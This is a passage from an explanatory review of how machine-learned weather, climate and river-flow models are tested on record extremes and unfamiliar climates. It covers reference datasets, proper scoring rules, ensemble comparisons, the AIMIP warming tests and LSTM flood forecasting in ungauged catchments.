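HRES has the smallest error when we measure each model against its own reference (0.87, compared with 1.42 or more for the others), but the largest when we measure them all against ERA5. The temperature rankings also reverse when the sample includes all weather, so the reversal isn't specific to extremes. The ranking still depends on the reference when cases are selected by forecast. Where HRES and GraphCast both predicted a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, but HRES had the smaller error against HRES-fc0.

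Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison with HRES-fc0 as the common reference, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational data. HRES again performed best. But HRES-fc0 comes from the same physical model as HRES, so using it as the reference may slightly favour HRES, just as using ERA5 favours models trained on it.

The wind results are harder to attribute to the reference data. HRES had a smaller error on observed wind records than all three learned models, whichever datasets were used to select the records and measure the errors. With ERA5 used for both, its error two days ahead was 1.35 metres per second, compared with 1.50 to 1.60 for the learned models. This is the most robust part of the original result, but it still depends on selecting cases by outcome. Where HRES and a learned model both predicted a wind record, the learned model had the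 smaller error against ERA5. HRES also predicted 4,438 wind records on this grid, while ERA5 contained only 2,676, so part of its success on observed records may come from predicting strong winds too often.

### Scores that count false alarms

One way out of the forecaster's dilemma is to ask for probabilities and use a proper score, which is best on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The standard choice in weather forecasting is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

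CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and y is the temperature that occurs. 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. The integral runs over all temperatures. A lower score is better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the size of the error.

In the example, a forecast that gives 38 and 42 degrees a probability of ½ each has F(z) = ½ between them. The squared difference is ¼ over a range of 4 degrees, so the CRPS is 1 whichever outcome occurs. The three forecasts in the earlier table all have an average CRPS of 2.

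The tail-weighted CRPS uses the same integral but includes only temperatures beyond a chosen threshold, such as the record. With a threshold of 41, the forecast that gives both probabilities scores ¼ every day. The forecast of "always 40" scores 1 on record days and 0 on other days, and "always 42" scores the reverse. Both average ½, so exaggeration no longer helps. The random run also averages ½.

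In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues described a way to apply this score to models that give only one value, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They turned each forecast into probabilities using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model, at the same place and lead time. The method assumes only that a higher forecast never makes high values less likely. They call the resulting score the weighted potential CRPS.

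The comparison covered HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with 702 starting times in 2020 and 29,040 grid points across land and sea. ERA5 was the reference for every model. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records at every lead time and for every variable tested: temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall. FuXi also did well.

This result shows that the learned forecasts contain information about records, even though the forecast values may be too mild. Suppose the existing record is 41 degrees, and a model forecasts 39 before every 42-degree day and 37 before every 38-degree day. The model never forecasts a new record, but anyone who knows this pattern can predict every record-breaking day, so its potential score is perfect. The score also can't rule out the soft cap proposed by Zhang and colleagues, because squeezing extreme forecasts together without changing their order doesn't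 change the score.

The word "potential" also matters because the probabilities came from the test year's outcomes, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. If the method is fitted only to earlier years, it can assign probability only to values that have already occurred. It therefore gives every new record a probability of zero, and every model gets the same score on records. Forecasters would need another method to turn the models' forecasts into useful warnings.

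The October 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues, which Zhang co-authored, is the closest thing to a reply from the original group. It compares HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora. All four started from the same ECMWF data for 2022, and the researchers checked them against that data too. The table shows the results for heat records, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

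| Model | Records missed (%) | Predicted records that did not occur (%) | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 65 | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but the share of its predictions that were false alarms was the highest. It missed 62 per cent of wind records, while each learned model missed at least 90 per cent.

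When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES generally came first, as it had in the original study. It came last at longer lead times on a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. However, that score favours models that rarely predict records. If the record is 41, a forecast of 40 followed by an outcome of 42 gets a penalty of 1 point, but a forecast of 42 followed by an outcome of 40 gets a penalty of 3. With the weighted potential CRPS, HRES did best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones.

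They then split the weighted squared error into how well the forecasts distinguish likely records from unlikely ones and how far their values are systematically off. The forecasts from all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather's had somewhat less. Most of the difference in scores came from systematic errors in the values. Biegert and colleagues conclude that HRES's advantage on records seems to depend on scoring only the records that occurred. However, they didn't repeat the comparison of precision at equal recall, which had also favoured HRES even though it counts false alarms.

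How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more record is a value judgement that no score can settle. An agency that considers a missed heatwave much worse than a false alarm may reasonably prefer HRES to a model with a better weighted squared error. If forecasts give probabilities, the people who issue the warnings can make this choice themselves.

### Comparing ensembles of forecasts

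The original study covered only deterministic models. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because these models train on the same historical data, and in May 2026 described their evaluation of them as ongoing. Engelke, a co-author, told Tandon that models producing several possible futures are more likely to capture a record.

Wessel and colleagues compared IFS-ENS with two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. The forecasts covered temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, on the same fine grid that Zhang and colleagues used. All systems started from ECMWF's operational data, and the main comparison used HRES-fc0 as the truth. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum for 1979–2017 at the same place, month and hour.

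Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was above every IFS-ENS member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the observed one.

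These percentages are also based on cases selected by outcome, and an ensemble can improve them just by spreading its members more widely. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, the squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24 per cent better than IFS-ENS's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better. Both models also had better tail-weighted CRPS than IFS-ENS.

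They also checked the ensembles' tail calibration, meaning whether extreme events occur as often as predicted and with the predicted range of severity. In forecasts three days ahead, 1.48 heat records occurred for every one that IFS-ENS predicted, counting its predictions as the sum of its probabilities. The ratio for WeatherNext 2 was about 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. The severity of extremes also closely matched the predictions of both learned ensembles.

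Weather services usually correct an ensemble for known errors before using it, so Wessel and colleagues added a version of IFS-ENS with a simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to between 9 and 16 per cent, as low as for WeatherNext 2. This was partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, with only 0.72 occurring for each one predicted. Its Brier score improved by 14 per cent, which was not enough to match the learned ensembles. Much of the weakness of IFS-ENS on surface temperature therefore comes from errors that statistics can correct.

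The choice of reference data also mattered here. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 by this definition and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the learned ensembles no longer won consistently, and IFS-ENS had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC. An older version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, had trained only on ERA5, and it beat IFS-ENS when judged against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0.

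Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 per cent three days ahead and by 19 per cent three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen improved it by 7 and 16 per cent. The stations aren't a fully independent check, because ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both use their measurements, but none of the models trained directly on those measurements. The gap in missed records was narrower than on the grid. At the stations, 50 to 52 per cent of records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for IFS-ENS.

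### Records broken by a wide margin

*Beyond the record* examines whether the advantage holds as records become more extreme. It compares IFS-ENS with the learned ensembles WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast). The forecasts are again for land in 2022, but they extend to ten days ahead and use a coarser grid. ERA5 is the main reference. The researchers measured how far a value exceeded the 1979–2021 record in units of local variability, defined as the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest value.

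For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over IFS-ENS grew as the threshold was set further above the old record. Two days ahead, their tail-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 per cent better when the threshold was the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better when it was two standard deviations higher. Ten days ahead, it was 2 to 10 per cent better at the old record and 26 to 46 per cent better at the higher threshold.

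For wind at the old record, three of the learned ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than IFS-ENS two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29 per cent worse. The advantage shrank at longer lead times and further beyond the record, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5 per cent worse than IFS-ENS.

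The heat result is less decisive than it looks. Only 28 heat values, counted by grid cell and time, were two standard deviations beyond the record, and some probably belonged to the same heatwaves. On these, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18 per cent worse than that of IFS-ENS. WeatherNext 2 did better overall because it gave less probability to extreme heat when none occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it doesn't show that a model predicts extreme heat accurately when it occurs. For cold values equally far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 predicted the events themselves better than IFS-ENS, with an average tail-weighted CRPS of 0.38 degrees compared with 0.74.

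IFS-ENS gave these deep heat records about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wessel and colleagues that it predicts heat records too rarely, but the two studies used different grids, reference data and record depths. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model than IFS-ENS uses. Wherever the newer version is consistently warmer, an ordinary hot day in its forecast can count as a deep record by ERA5's standard. *Beyond the record* acknowledges that part of the growing heat advantage may come from this mismatch.

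Repeating the test with HRES-fc0 as the truth changed the results near the old record. There, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, which had trained only on ERA5, now generally did worse than IFS-ENS on heat. They still improved relative to IFS-ENS as the heat exceeded the record by a larger margin, and in most cases they ended up doing better. But this test kept the record levels from ERA5, so it doesn't completely remove the mismatch.

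### The cyclones of 2025

Surface temperature suits statistical tests because it varies smoothly and provides many examples. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tests learned ensembles on tropical cyclones, which are rarer and have much sharper features. Its most recent comparison covers 53 storms from 2025 and includes FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), an operational version of GenCast, and IFS-ENS. Each ensemble had 49 members.

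To score the tracks, the researchers turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and checked how much probability lay around the storm's true position. They kept the 41 storms that all three ensembles tracked often enough for a comparison. FGN scored better than IFS-ENS on about 90 per cent of them, and GenCast scored better than IFS-ENS on 78 per cent. The track score ignores members in which the storm never appears, but this doesn't explain FGN's advantage. Across all 53 storms, an average of 79 per cent of FGN's members produced the right cyclone, compared with 66 per cent for IFS-ENS.

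FGN and GenCast also had better CRPS for wind and pressure, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe. But both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10 per cent of HRES-fc0 on average. The researchers took the strongest wind in each member before averaging, so disagreement between members about the storm's location would not lower the average and doesn't explain the underestimates.

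The training data are a more likely explanation. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and FGN and GenCast trained mainly on ERA5, then more briefly on HRES-fc0. Their storms stayed close in strength to those in ERA5. If this explanation is right, the models have learned to reproduce ERA5's underestimates, which is a different failure from being unable to extrapolate beyond the training data.

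The models reproduced the tendency for storms with lower pressure to have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed, which would be −1 if lower pressure always meant stronger wind, was −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 for HRES-fc0. This is a much easier test than the gradient-wind balance that FourCastNet failed, because it doesn't require the right wind speed for a given pressure.

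These results cover only known storms that reached hurricane strength, so they don't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form. In another benchmark, TCBench, an American physical ensemble called GEFS forecast storm tracks more accurately than the learned ensembles, although that benchmark used different models, seasons and scoring.

### Is a local record new to a global model?

Zhang and colleagues treat a record as out-of-distribution because at least one variable lies outside its previous range for that place and month. This definition is easy to apply and identifies the events for which people are least prepared. But a global model learns from every place and month at once, so a local record may still fall within the range of its training data. When Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, hotter countries had already recorded that temperature. A January record may even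 be an ordinary April temperature in the same place.

The soft cap that Zhang and colleagues proposed would make sense if a model learned a separate temperature range for each place. But the forecasts of Dubai's rain, and the networks that learned about strong storms from other oceans, suggest that models can transfer at least some of what they learn between places.

A weather pattern can also be unfamiliar without breaking any record, because only the combination of values may be new, as with the wind and humidity behind Dubai's rain. Zhang and colleagues point out that one could instead define the training range as all the combinations that lie between past examples. But a global weather map contains so many values that almost any new map would fall outside that range, so the definition would not separate unusual weather from ordinary weather.

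Some of the records weren't new to the models, even at the locations where they were set. Wessel and colleagues counted values above the 1979–2017 maximum, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that they tested was trained on data up to 2021, so its training data included any records set from 2018 to 2021. Zhang and colleagues tested the operational version of GraphCast on 2020, but it had received extra training on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021. *Beyond the record* avoids this problem by using all data up to 2021 to define the records and testing only on 2022.

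The ensemble results rule out a strict version of the cap, in which a model could never exceed the local maximum in its training data. Such a model would give every new record a probability of zero, but all four learned ensembles in *Beyond the record* gave heat records a positive probability. Learned ensembles may still be unreliable for weather without precedent anywhere in the world. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't exclude such a limit, but show that it doesn't currently make the learned ensembles' forecasts of record heat worse than those of IFS-ENS. They suggest looking for it by removing extreme events from the training data, or by testing on extremes from large sets of climate simulations that weren't used in training.

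## Testing climate models in a world warmer than the record

Forecasters can check a forecast of record heat within days, but nobody can check a projection for 2100 in time to use it. Unlike weather models, climate models are used to estimate how often each kind of weather will occur under a given forcing, such as a higher concentration of carbon dioxide. The forcing hardly changes during a ten-day forecast, and the starting state already reflects the warming so far. Over a century, the forcing may change a great deal, which would alter the rule that a learned model has to reproduce.

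The historical record contains only one example of such a change. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* points out that greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles, many of them from pollution) and other influences varied together in that record. A model trained on observations may therefore learn correlations that fail when one influence changes without the others.

### Checks that need no observation of the future

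Researchers can still rule out models that behave implausibly, for example by checking whether a long simulation stays stable. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network that steps the global atmosphere forward six hours at a time, with sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide as inputs. It has simulated 1,000 years without breaking down. A later version did the same in three of four climates (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2 in global machine learned weather-climate emulators*). In the fourth, the stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and the average temperature near the ground then rose by 1.6 degrees in about eight years, although the forcing had not changed.

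A stable model can still get slow behaviour wrong. High above the equator, the winds reverse direction and then return to their original direction in a cycle of about 28 months. In *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator, ACE2, and a Hybrid Model, NeuralGCM*, Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) found no regular cycle in any of 37 ACE2 simulations, and the winds in the hybrid NeuralGCM usually kept blowing in one direction. They suggest that training on steps of hours to days does little to make a network learn a process this slow. Many physical models also fail to reproduce the cycle.

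Another check is whether the energy stored in the atmosphere changes only by the amount that enters minus the amount that leaves. Researchers also know some features that a warmer world should have, such as more warming over land than over the ocean. This is partly because dry ground has less water to evaporate and so loses less heat that way.

For less obvious features, researchers can look for agreement among physical models. *Global and regional climate feedbacks in response to uniform warming and cooling*, by Ringer, Bodas-Salcedo and Webb, compares nine such models with the sea surface made 4 degrees warmer and 4 degrees colder. In all nine, the feedbacks that limit temperature change were weaker under warming than under cooling, mainly because of water vapour in the tropics. Such agreement is useful but not proof, since physical models share many assumptions and could all be wrong in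 the same way.

### Recent years as a mild test

Learned models can be tested on the past few years, which were warmer than most of their training data. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined such models' forecasts of land temperature for the northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Nine days ahead, a newer version of FourCastNet was 0.45 degrees too cold on average and Pangu-Weather was 0.07 degrees too cold. Landsberg and Barnes found that the forecasts most resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, and they suspect the models are pulled towards the average of their training data, which centres on the late 1990s.

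Their results only partly fit that explanation. A bias towards an older climate should grow as the forecast gets longer, but Pangu-Weather's error was larger two days ahead (0.26 degrees) than nine days ahead. The forecasts also started from American weather data but were compared with ERA5, so differences between the two datasets may have contributed to the error. FourCastNet's hottest forecasts were 0.91 degrees too cold, while its coldest had almost no error. Landsberg and Barnes attribute this to a shortage of modern heat in the training data, but a uniform cold shift combined with ordinary smoothing would produce much the same pattern.

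ACE2 was 0.35 degrees too cold over land in the winters of 1996 to 2010, even though it received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. The error arose within the range of its training data, which included the warmer years from 2011 onwards.

### Eight models and a warmer sea

In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) gave learned and hybrid climate models a common test. Six groups entered eight models, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, using observed sea surface temperature and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period, though one model, DLESyM, had trained on the first 18 months of it.

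Most of the learned models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4 did, a physical model from a US government laboratory. Their responses to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, were also slightly more accurate. But they had trained on ERA5, and nobody had tuned CM4 directly to it. The CM4 simulation also ended in 2014, so the comparison covers only years that the learned models had trained on and gives little evidence of how well they would simulate an unfamiliar climate.

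The groups then repeated the simulations with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer everywhere. There are no observations to check these results against, and a sea 4 degrees warmer with carbon dioxide at historical levels isn't a realistic forecast. But physical models agree that the land should warm more than the sea. The table compares the results of this test with those for recent years. It omits the eighth entry, a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD based on the same simulation.

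| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Mostly captured | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Mostly captured | Warms, without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Cools |

The three models that cooled the land were the same three that had underestimated recent warming, so checking models against observed warming was useful for spotting this failure. But the two ArchesWeather models tracked recent warming and still missed the contrast between land and sea, so the check doesn't reveal every error. Several models that failed on temperature still predicted, as CM4 did, that rain would increase in the wettest parts of the tropics. A plausible map of one variable is therefore weak evidence that the others are right.

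The way some groups filled in missing sea surface temperatures over land might have caused some of the failures. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, but most neural networks need a number in every grid cell. These groups filled the land with a constant and left it unchanged when they warmed the sea, which gave the network a map unlike any in its training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ArchesWeather models used a constant and didn't cool the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land even though it needed no fill values.

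Supplying the sea surface temperature also makes the test easier, because it keeps the air above the ocean close to the right temperature even when the model makes errors. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) instead couples ACE2 to a physical model of the full ocean, which calculates the sea surface temperature. The simulated sea surface cooled after 1980, apparently because ACE2 produced too large a decline in the sunlight reaching the ocean. El Niño also almost disappeared from the simulation.

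### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP's rules barred models from using carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so each value roughly identifies a date. A network can use these values to memorise when individual events happened, such as a major El Niño, without learning what caused them. This doesn't help it make predictions beyond the training period, because it has memorised no events for those dates.

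A learned model can also mistake an effect of sea warming for a direct effect of carbon dioxide. Suppose that over the training period the sea surface warms by 0.5 degrees, carbon dioxide rises by 60 parts per million, and the air warms by 0.6 degrees. One model learns that the air warms by 1.2 degrees for each degree of sea warming. Another learns that it warms by 0.01 degrees for each part per million of carbon dioxide. Both fit the record, but if the sea warms by 4 degrees and carbon dioxide stays the same, the first predicts 4.8 degrees of air warming and the second predicts none.

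ACE2 behaved rather like the second model. Clark and colleagues tested ACE2-SHiELD, a version trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physical atmosphere model. When they held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the sea warm as observed, it simulated about 0.3 degrees of warming between 1980 and 2020, which is unrealistically little. When they made the sea 4 degrees warmer, it simulated cooling over land.

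Leaving carbon dioxide out removes this shortcut, but it doesn't make the network learn the right relationship with sea temperature. The original ACE2 reproduced the historical warming with carbon dioxide as an input. ACE2.1-ERA5, its counterpart in AIMIP, didn't have that input and failed to reproduce much of the warming. The sea temperatures contained the necessary information, because physical models given the observed sea temperatures reproduce the historical warming even with carbon dioxide held at pre-industrial levels.

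Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to fix this without adding carbon dioxide or new data. During training they hid up to 20 of the network's inputs at random, so that it couldn't rely too heavily on any one. They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature field and supplied that average separately, which makes the network's inputs for a uniformly warmer world more like those for the one it was trained on.

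When combined with the subtraction, hiding inputs reduced the shortfall in the warming trend for 2015 to 2024 from 0.28 to 0.18 degrees per decade, but without the subtraction it increased the temperature errors in those years. The repair also made the simulated atmosphere drift further from the observed amount of water in the test period. These results come from one training run per version, although models on a coarser grid, each trained five times, showed a similar pattern for temperature.

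### Training on simulated climates

A physical model can produce data that separate two causes when the record doesn't. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) took a first step by training ACE2 on SHiELD simulations of climates that had settled at one, two and four times a recent concentration of carbon dioxide. It then coupled ACE2 to a slab ocean, a simple physical model that treats the upper ocean as a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. The coupled model accurately reproduced SHiELD's climate at three times the concentration, including its extreme rainfall. ACE2 had not been trained at that concentration, but it lies between two of the training values.

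ACE2-SOM responded incorrectly to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The ocean takes years to warm, which should slow warming in the lower atmosphere. But the model's atmosphere reached the climate for quadrupled carbon dioxide within about 90 days, while the ocean beneath it had barely warmed. Its energy balance was also wrong. In the training data, high carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean.

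Clark and colleagues therefore used SHiELD to simulate climates that would never occur naturally. In nine five-year simulations, they warmed the sea by 1 degree per year and changed carbon dioxide to a random level every 30 days. The random levels ranged from a quarter of a central level to four times it. The central level was a recent concentration in three of the simulations, twice that in another three and four times that in the last three. They then trained a new version of ACE on 90 years of data, a third of it from these simulations and the rest from the historical period and the settled climates.

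With the sea 4 degrees warmer, this version's pattern of warming typically differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 degrees. It also followed SHiELD's gradual adjustment for ten years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Networks trained on 90 years without the random simulations did worse on both tests. Forcing those networks to conserve energy helped somewhat but couldn't make up for the missing data. A network trained with the random simulations roughly conserved energy even without being forced to.

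### Is the warmer world still unseen?

The random simulations included seas up to 5 degrees warmer and many concentrations of carbon dioxide. The test with a sea 4 degrees warmer therefore lies inside the training range for both. The test was new in combining that warming with the observed year-to-year changes in the sea, such as El Niño. In the terms used for the thrown ball, this is recombination, whereas the original version of ACE2 was tested on extrapolation.

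The sudden quadrupling is a better example of transfer. The random simulations did include high carbon dioxide above a cool sea, but the network trained on sequences of at most five days and always received the sea temperature from outside. In the test, its own predicted heat flows warmed the slab ocean for ten years, and the result still followed SHiELD.

Adding the unseen condition to the training data is a sensible solution for someone who needs projections. But it counts against the claim that networks extract laws from the historical record, because the network separated the two causes only after a physical model had separated them in the data. The method also requires anticipating each influence and providing suitable training data for it. Clark and colleagues note that methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols can all vary independently of carbon dioxide, and aerosols also vary from region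 to region.

In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) point out that learned models trained this way reproduce the biases of the physical model and are just as hard to validate. SHiELD's atmosphere, for example, gains 1.13 watts per square metre that its calculated energy flows don't explain. Clark and colleagues built the same unexplained heating into their network's energy rule so that it would match SHiELD. The heating is nearly constant across climates, so it may have little effect on the difference between two of them. However, the error of 0.22 degrees is measured against SHiELD, and the error relative to the real Earth is unknown.

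The new version's advantage is its speed of about 775 simulated years a day on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to run the same scenario many times and estimate how often rare weather occurs. It is still an open question whether a learned model can both describe the observed climate better than physical models do and respond plausibly to new forcings.

### Physical models extrapolate too

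The standard measure of disagreement among physical models is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. It ranges from about 1.8 to 5.6 degrees across the CMIP6 generation of models. Parameterisations of turbulence, clouds and convection are a dominant source of this uncertainty.

A simple energy calculation shows why clouds matter so much. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it sheds the same amount again:

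warming = F / λ.

F is the trapped energy and λ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If clouds stay the same and λ is 1.6, the planet warms by 2.5 degrees. If clouds thin as the planet warms, so that it absorbs an extra 0.8 watts of sunlight per square metre for each degree, λ falls to 0.8 and the warming doubles to 5 degrees.

Both versions could have identical clouds today, so tuning a parameterisation to the present average cloud cover would not distinguish them, just as measurements at low speed could not determine the drag on a fast ball. The record also mixes the effect of warming on clouds with the direct effect of carbon dioxide, which changes clouds through its effect on infrared radiation. This ambiguity affects both physical and learned models.

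Modellers can at least estimate how much a model's constants can vary while it still fits observations. CliMA, a project that builds a hybrid climate model, adjusts the constants in its parameterisations until simulated statistics match observations, such as satellite measurements of cloud cover. It has also developed methods to find the range of constants that fit acceptably and to run projections across that range. The resulting spread of projections reflects only uncertainty in the constants, so the true answer may lie outside it if the formulas themselves have the wrong form.

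Physical models have one clear advantage in a changed climate: their equations for radiation and the conservation of energy apply at any concentration of carbon dioxide. A modeller can therefore change carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately without needing examples of each combination. Physical models give widely different estimates of how much the world will warm, but in all of them a warmer sea warms the land. In three of the learned models in AIMIP, the land cooled instead.

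Physical models have also failed some tests that learned models passed. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2, and a Hybrid Model, NeuralGCM*, compared temperature trends from 1981 to 2014 in models that were all given the observed sea temperature. Physical models warmed the upper air over the tropics too much, possibly because of how they represent convection. ACE2 and NeuralGCM both captured that trend, and ACE2 best reproduced how warming varied with height in the middle latitudes. Neither kind of model captured the drying of the south-western United States. ACE2 and NeuralGCM were trained on most of those years, but Rucker and colleagues found similar results for temperature trends in the held-out years.

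Physical models that calculate the ocean as well as the atmosphere don't reproduce the observed pattern of surface warming, according to *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025). A test that supplies sea surface temperatures doesn't reveal this error in physical models, just as it didn't reveal ACE2's.

However, physical models have made some correct predictions before the evidence existed. Rucker and colleagues note that these models predicted the unusually fast warming of the Arctic decades before anyone observed it. Learned climate models are too new to have such a record. Holding back the years from 2015 to 2024 is only a partial substitute, because the developers already knew how much the world had warmed.

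## Testing river-flow models in unmeasured catchments and larger floods

Hydrologists can learn from thousands of catchments (the areas of land that drain to a given point on a river), whereas climate modellers have only one Earth. They can train a model on some catchments, withhold others and compare its predictions for the withheld catchments with years of measured flow. Learned models have a longer record of beating physical models in this kind of test than in any other. Their results are less favourable in tests on larger floods and a warmer climate.

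### Why a physical river model needs local records

Most physical river models are conceptual, which means they represent a catchment as a few stores of water, such as snow, soil moisture and groundwater, with simple formulas for the flows between them. HBV, a widely used example, has about 15 constants. Process-based models, such as the US National Water Model, calculate in more detail how water moves over land and down channels.

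In the simplest conceptual model, a single store releases a fixed fraction k of its water each day. Hydrologists express water as a depth spread over the whole catchment so they can compare it with rainfall. If the store holds 50 millimetres and k is 0.1, the river carries 5 millimetres on the first day and 4.5 on the next. If k is 0.02, it carries 1 millimetre and then 0.98. Hydrologists can't work out k from rainfall alone, because it depends on the soil, rock and slope, but they can work it out from the flow record. If the flow falls by a tenth each day in dry weather, k is 0.1. Calibration estimates all the model's constants at once by searching for the combination that best reproduces the measured flow.

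When a river has no gauge, modellers have to take their model's constants from elsewhere. According to *AIFL* (2026), the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European physical forecasting system, takes them from gauged "donor" catchments with a similar location and climate. Modellers can also fit a traditional model to many catchments together, but Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors via machine learning* that this makes such models much less accurate than fitting them to a single catchment.

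### One network for hundreds of catchments

The standard learned model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes weather data day by day, often for the past 365 days, and updates a set of memory cells. It needs the memory because today's flow may depend on snow that fell months ago.

Unlike a conceptual model, an LSTM works best when it trains on many catchments together. Its inputs are weather data and fixed attributes of each catchment, such as area, slope, soil type and average climate. In one version by Kratzert and colleagues, these attributes control which memory cells the network uses for a given catchment, so that catchments with similar behaviour can share cells. The attributes replace locally calibrated constants, and they are available even for rivers whose flow nobody has measured.

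In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues tested how well a neural network predicts flow in unmeasured catchments, using about 30 years of daily data from 531 US catchments. The catchments ranged from 4 to 2,000 square kilometres and from very wet to very dry. The researchers divided them into groups, trained the network on all but one group, and predicted the flow in the remaining group. They repeated this until every catchment had predictions from a network trained without its flow data.

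The test setup favoured the physical model. The researchers calibrated SAC-SMA, an American conceptual model, on years of flow records from each catchment, while the LSTM had no local flow data. The LSTM was still more accurate on average.

The test catchments were new places, but many of them probably resembled catchments in the training data. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) describes a stricter split, in which 892 stations were randomly divided into two halves and a learned model trained on each half predicted only the other. The median R² was 0.58 (a perfect prediction scores 1), but the mean was only 0.32, so the models must have failed badly at some stations. Their average F1 score for detecting floods was 0.185. F1 combines precision and recall, and if the two were equal, this score would mean that the models caught fewer than one flood in five.

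### Forecasting floods around the world

*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) describes how Google applied the same idea globally, with an LSTM that forecasts daily flow up to seven days ahead. Google tested it at 5,680 gauges, again predicting flow at each gauge with a network trained without that gauge's data, and compared its F1 scores with those of GloFAS. The table gives the percentage of gauges at which each system did better. A 10-year flood is a flow that the river reaches once in ten years on average.

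| Flood | LSTM better | Equal | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year | 64 | 1 | 35 |
| 2-year | 70 | 3 | 27 |
| 5-year | 60 | 13 | 27 |
| 10-year | 49 | 27 | 24 |

The LSTM scored better than GloFAS at about twice as many gauges as it scored worse, even for 10-year floods. Ties became more common as floods got larger, probably because each record contains few large floods. The physical model again had an advantage, because its scores included places and periods used in its calibration. Recalibrating it for each split would have taken too much computation. But the comparison was between two complete forecasting systems, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from learning.

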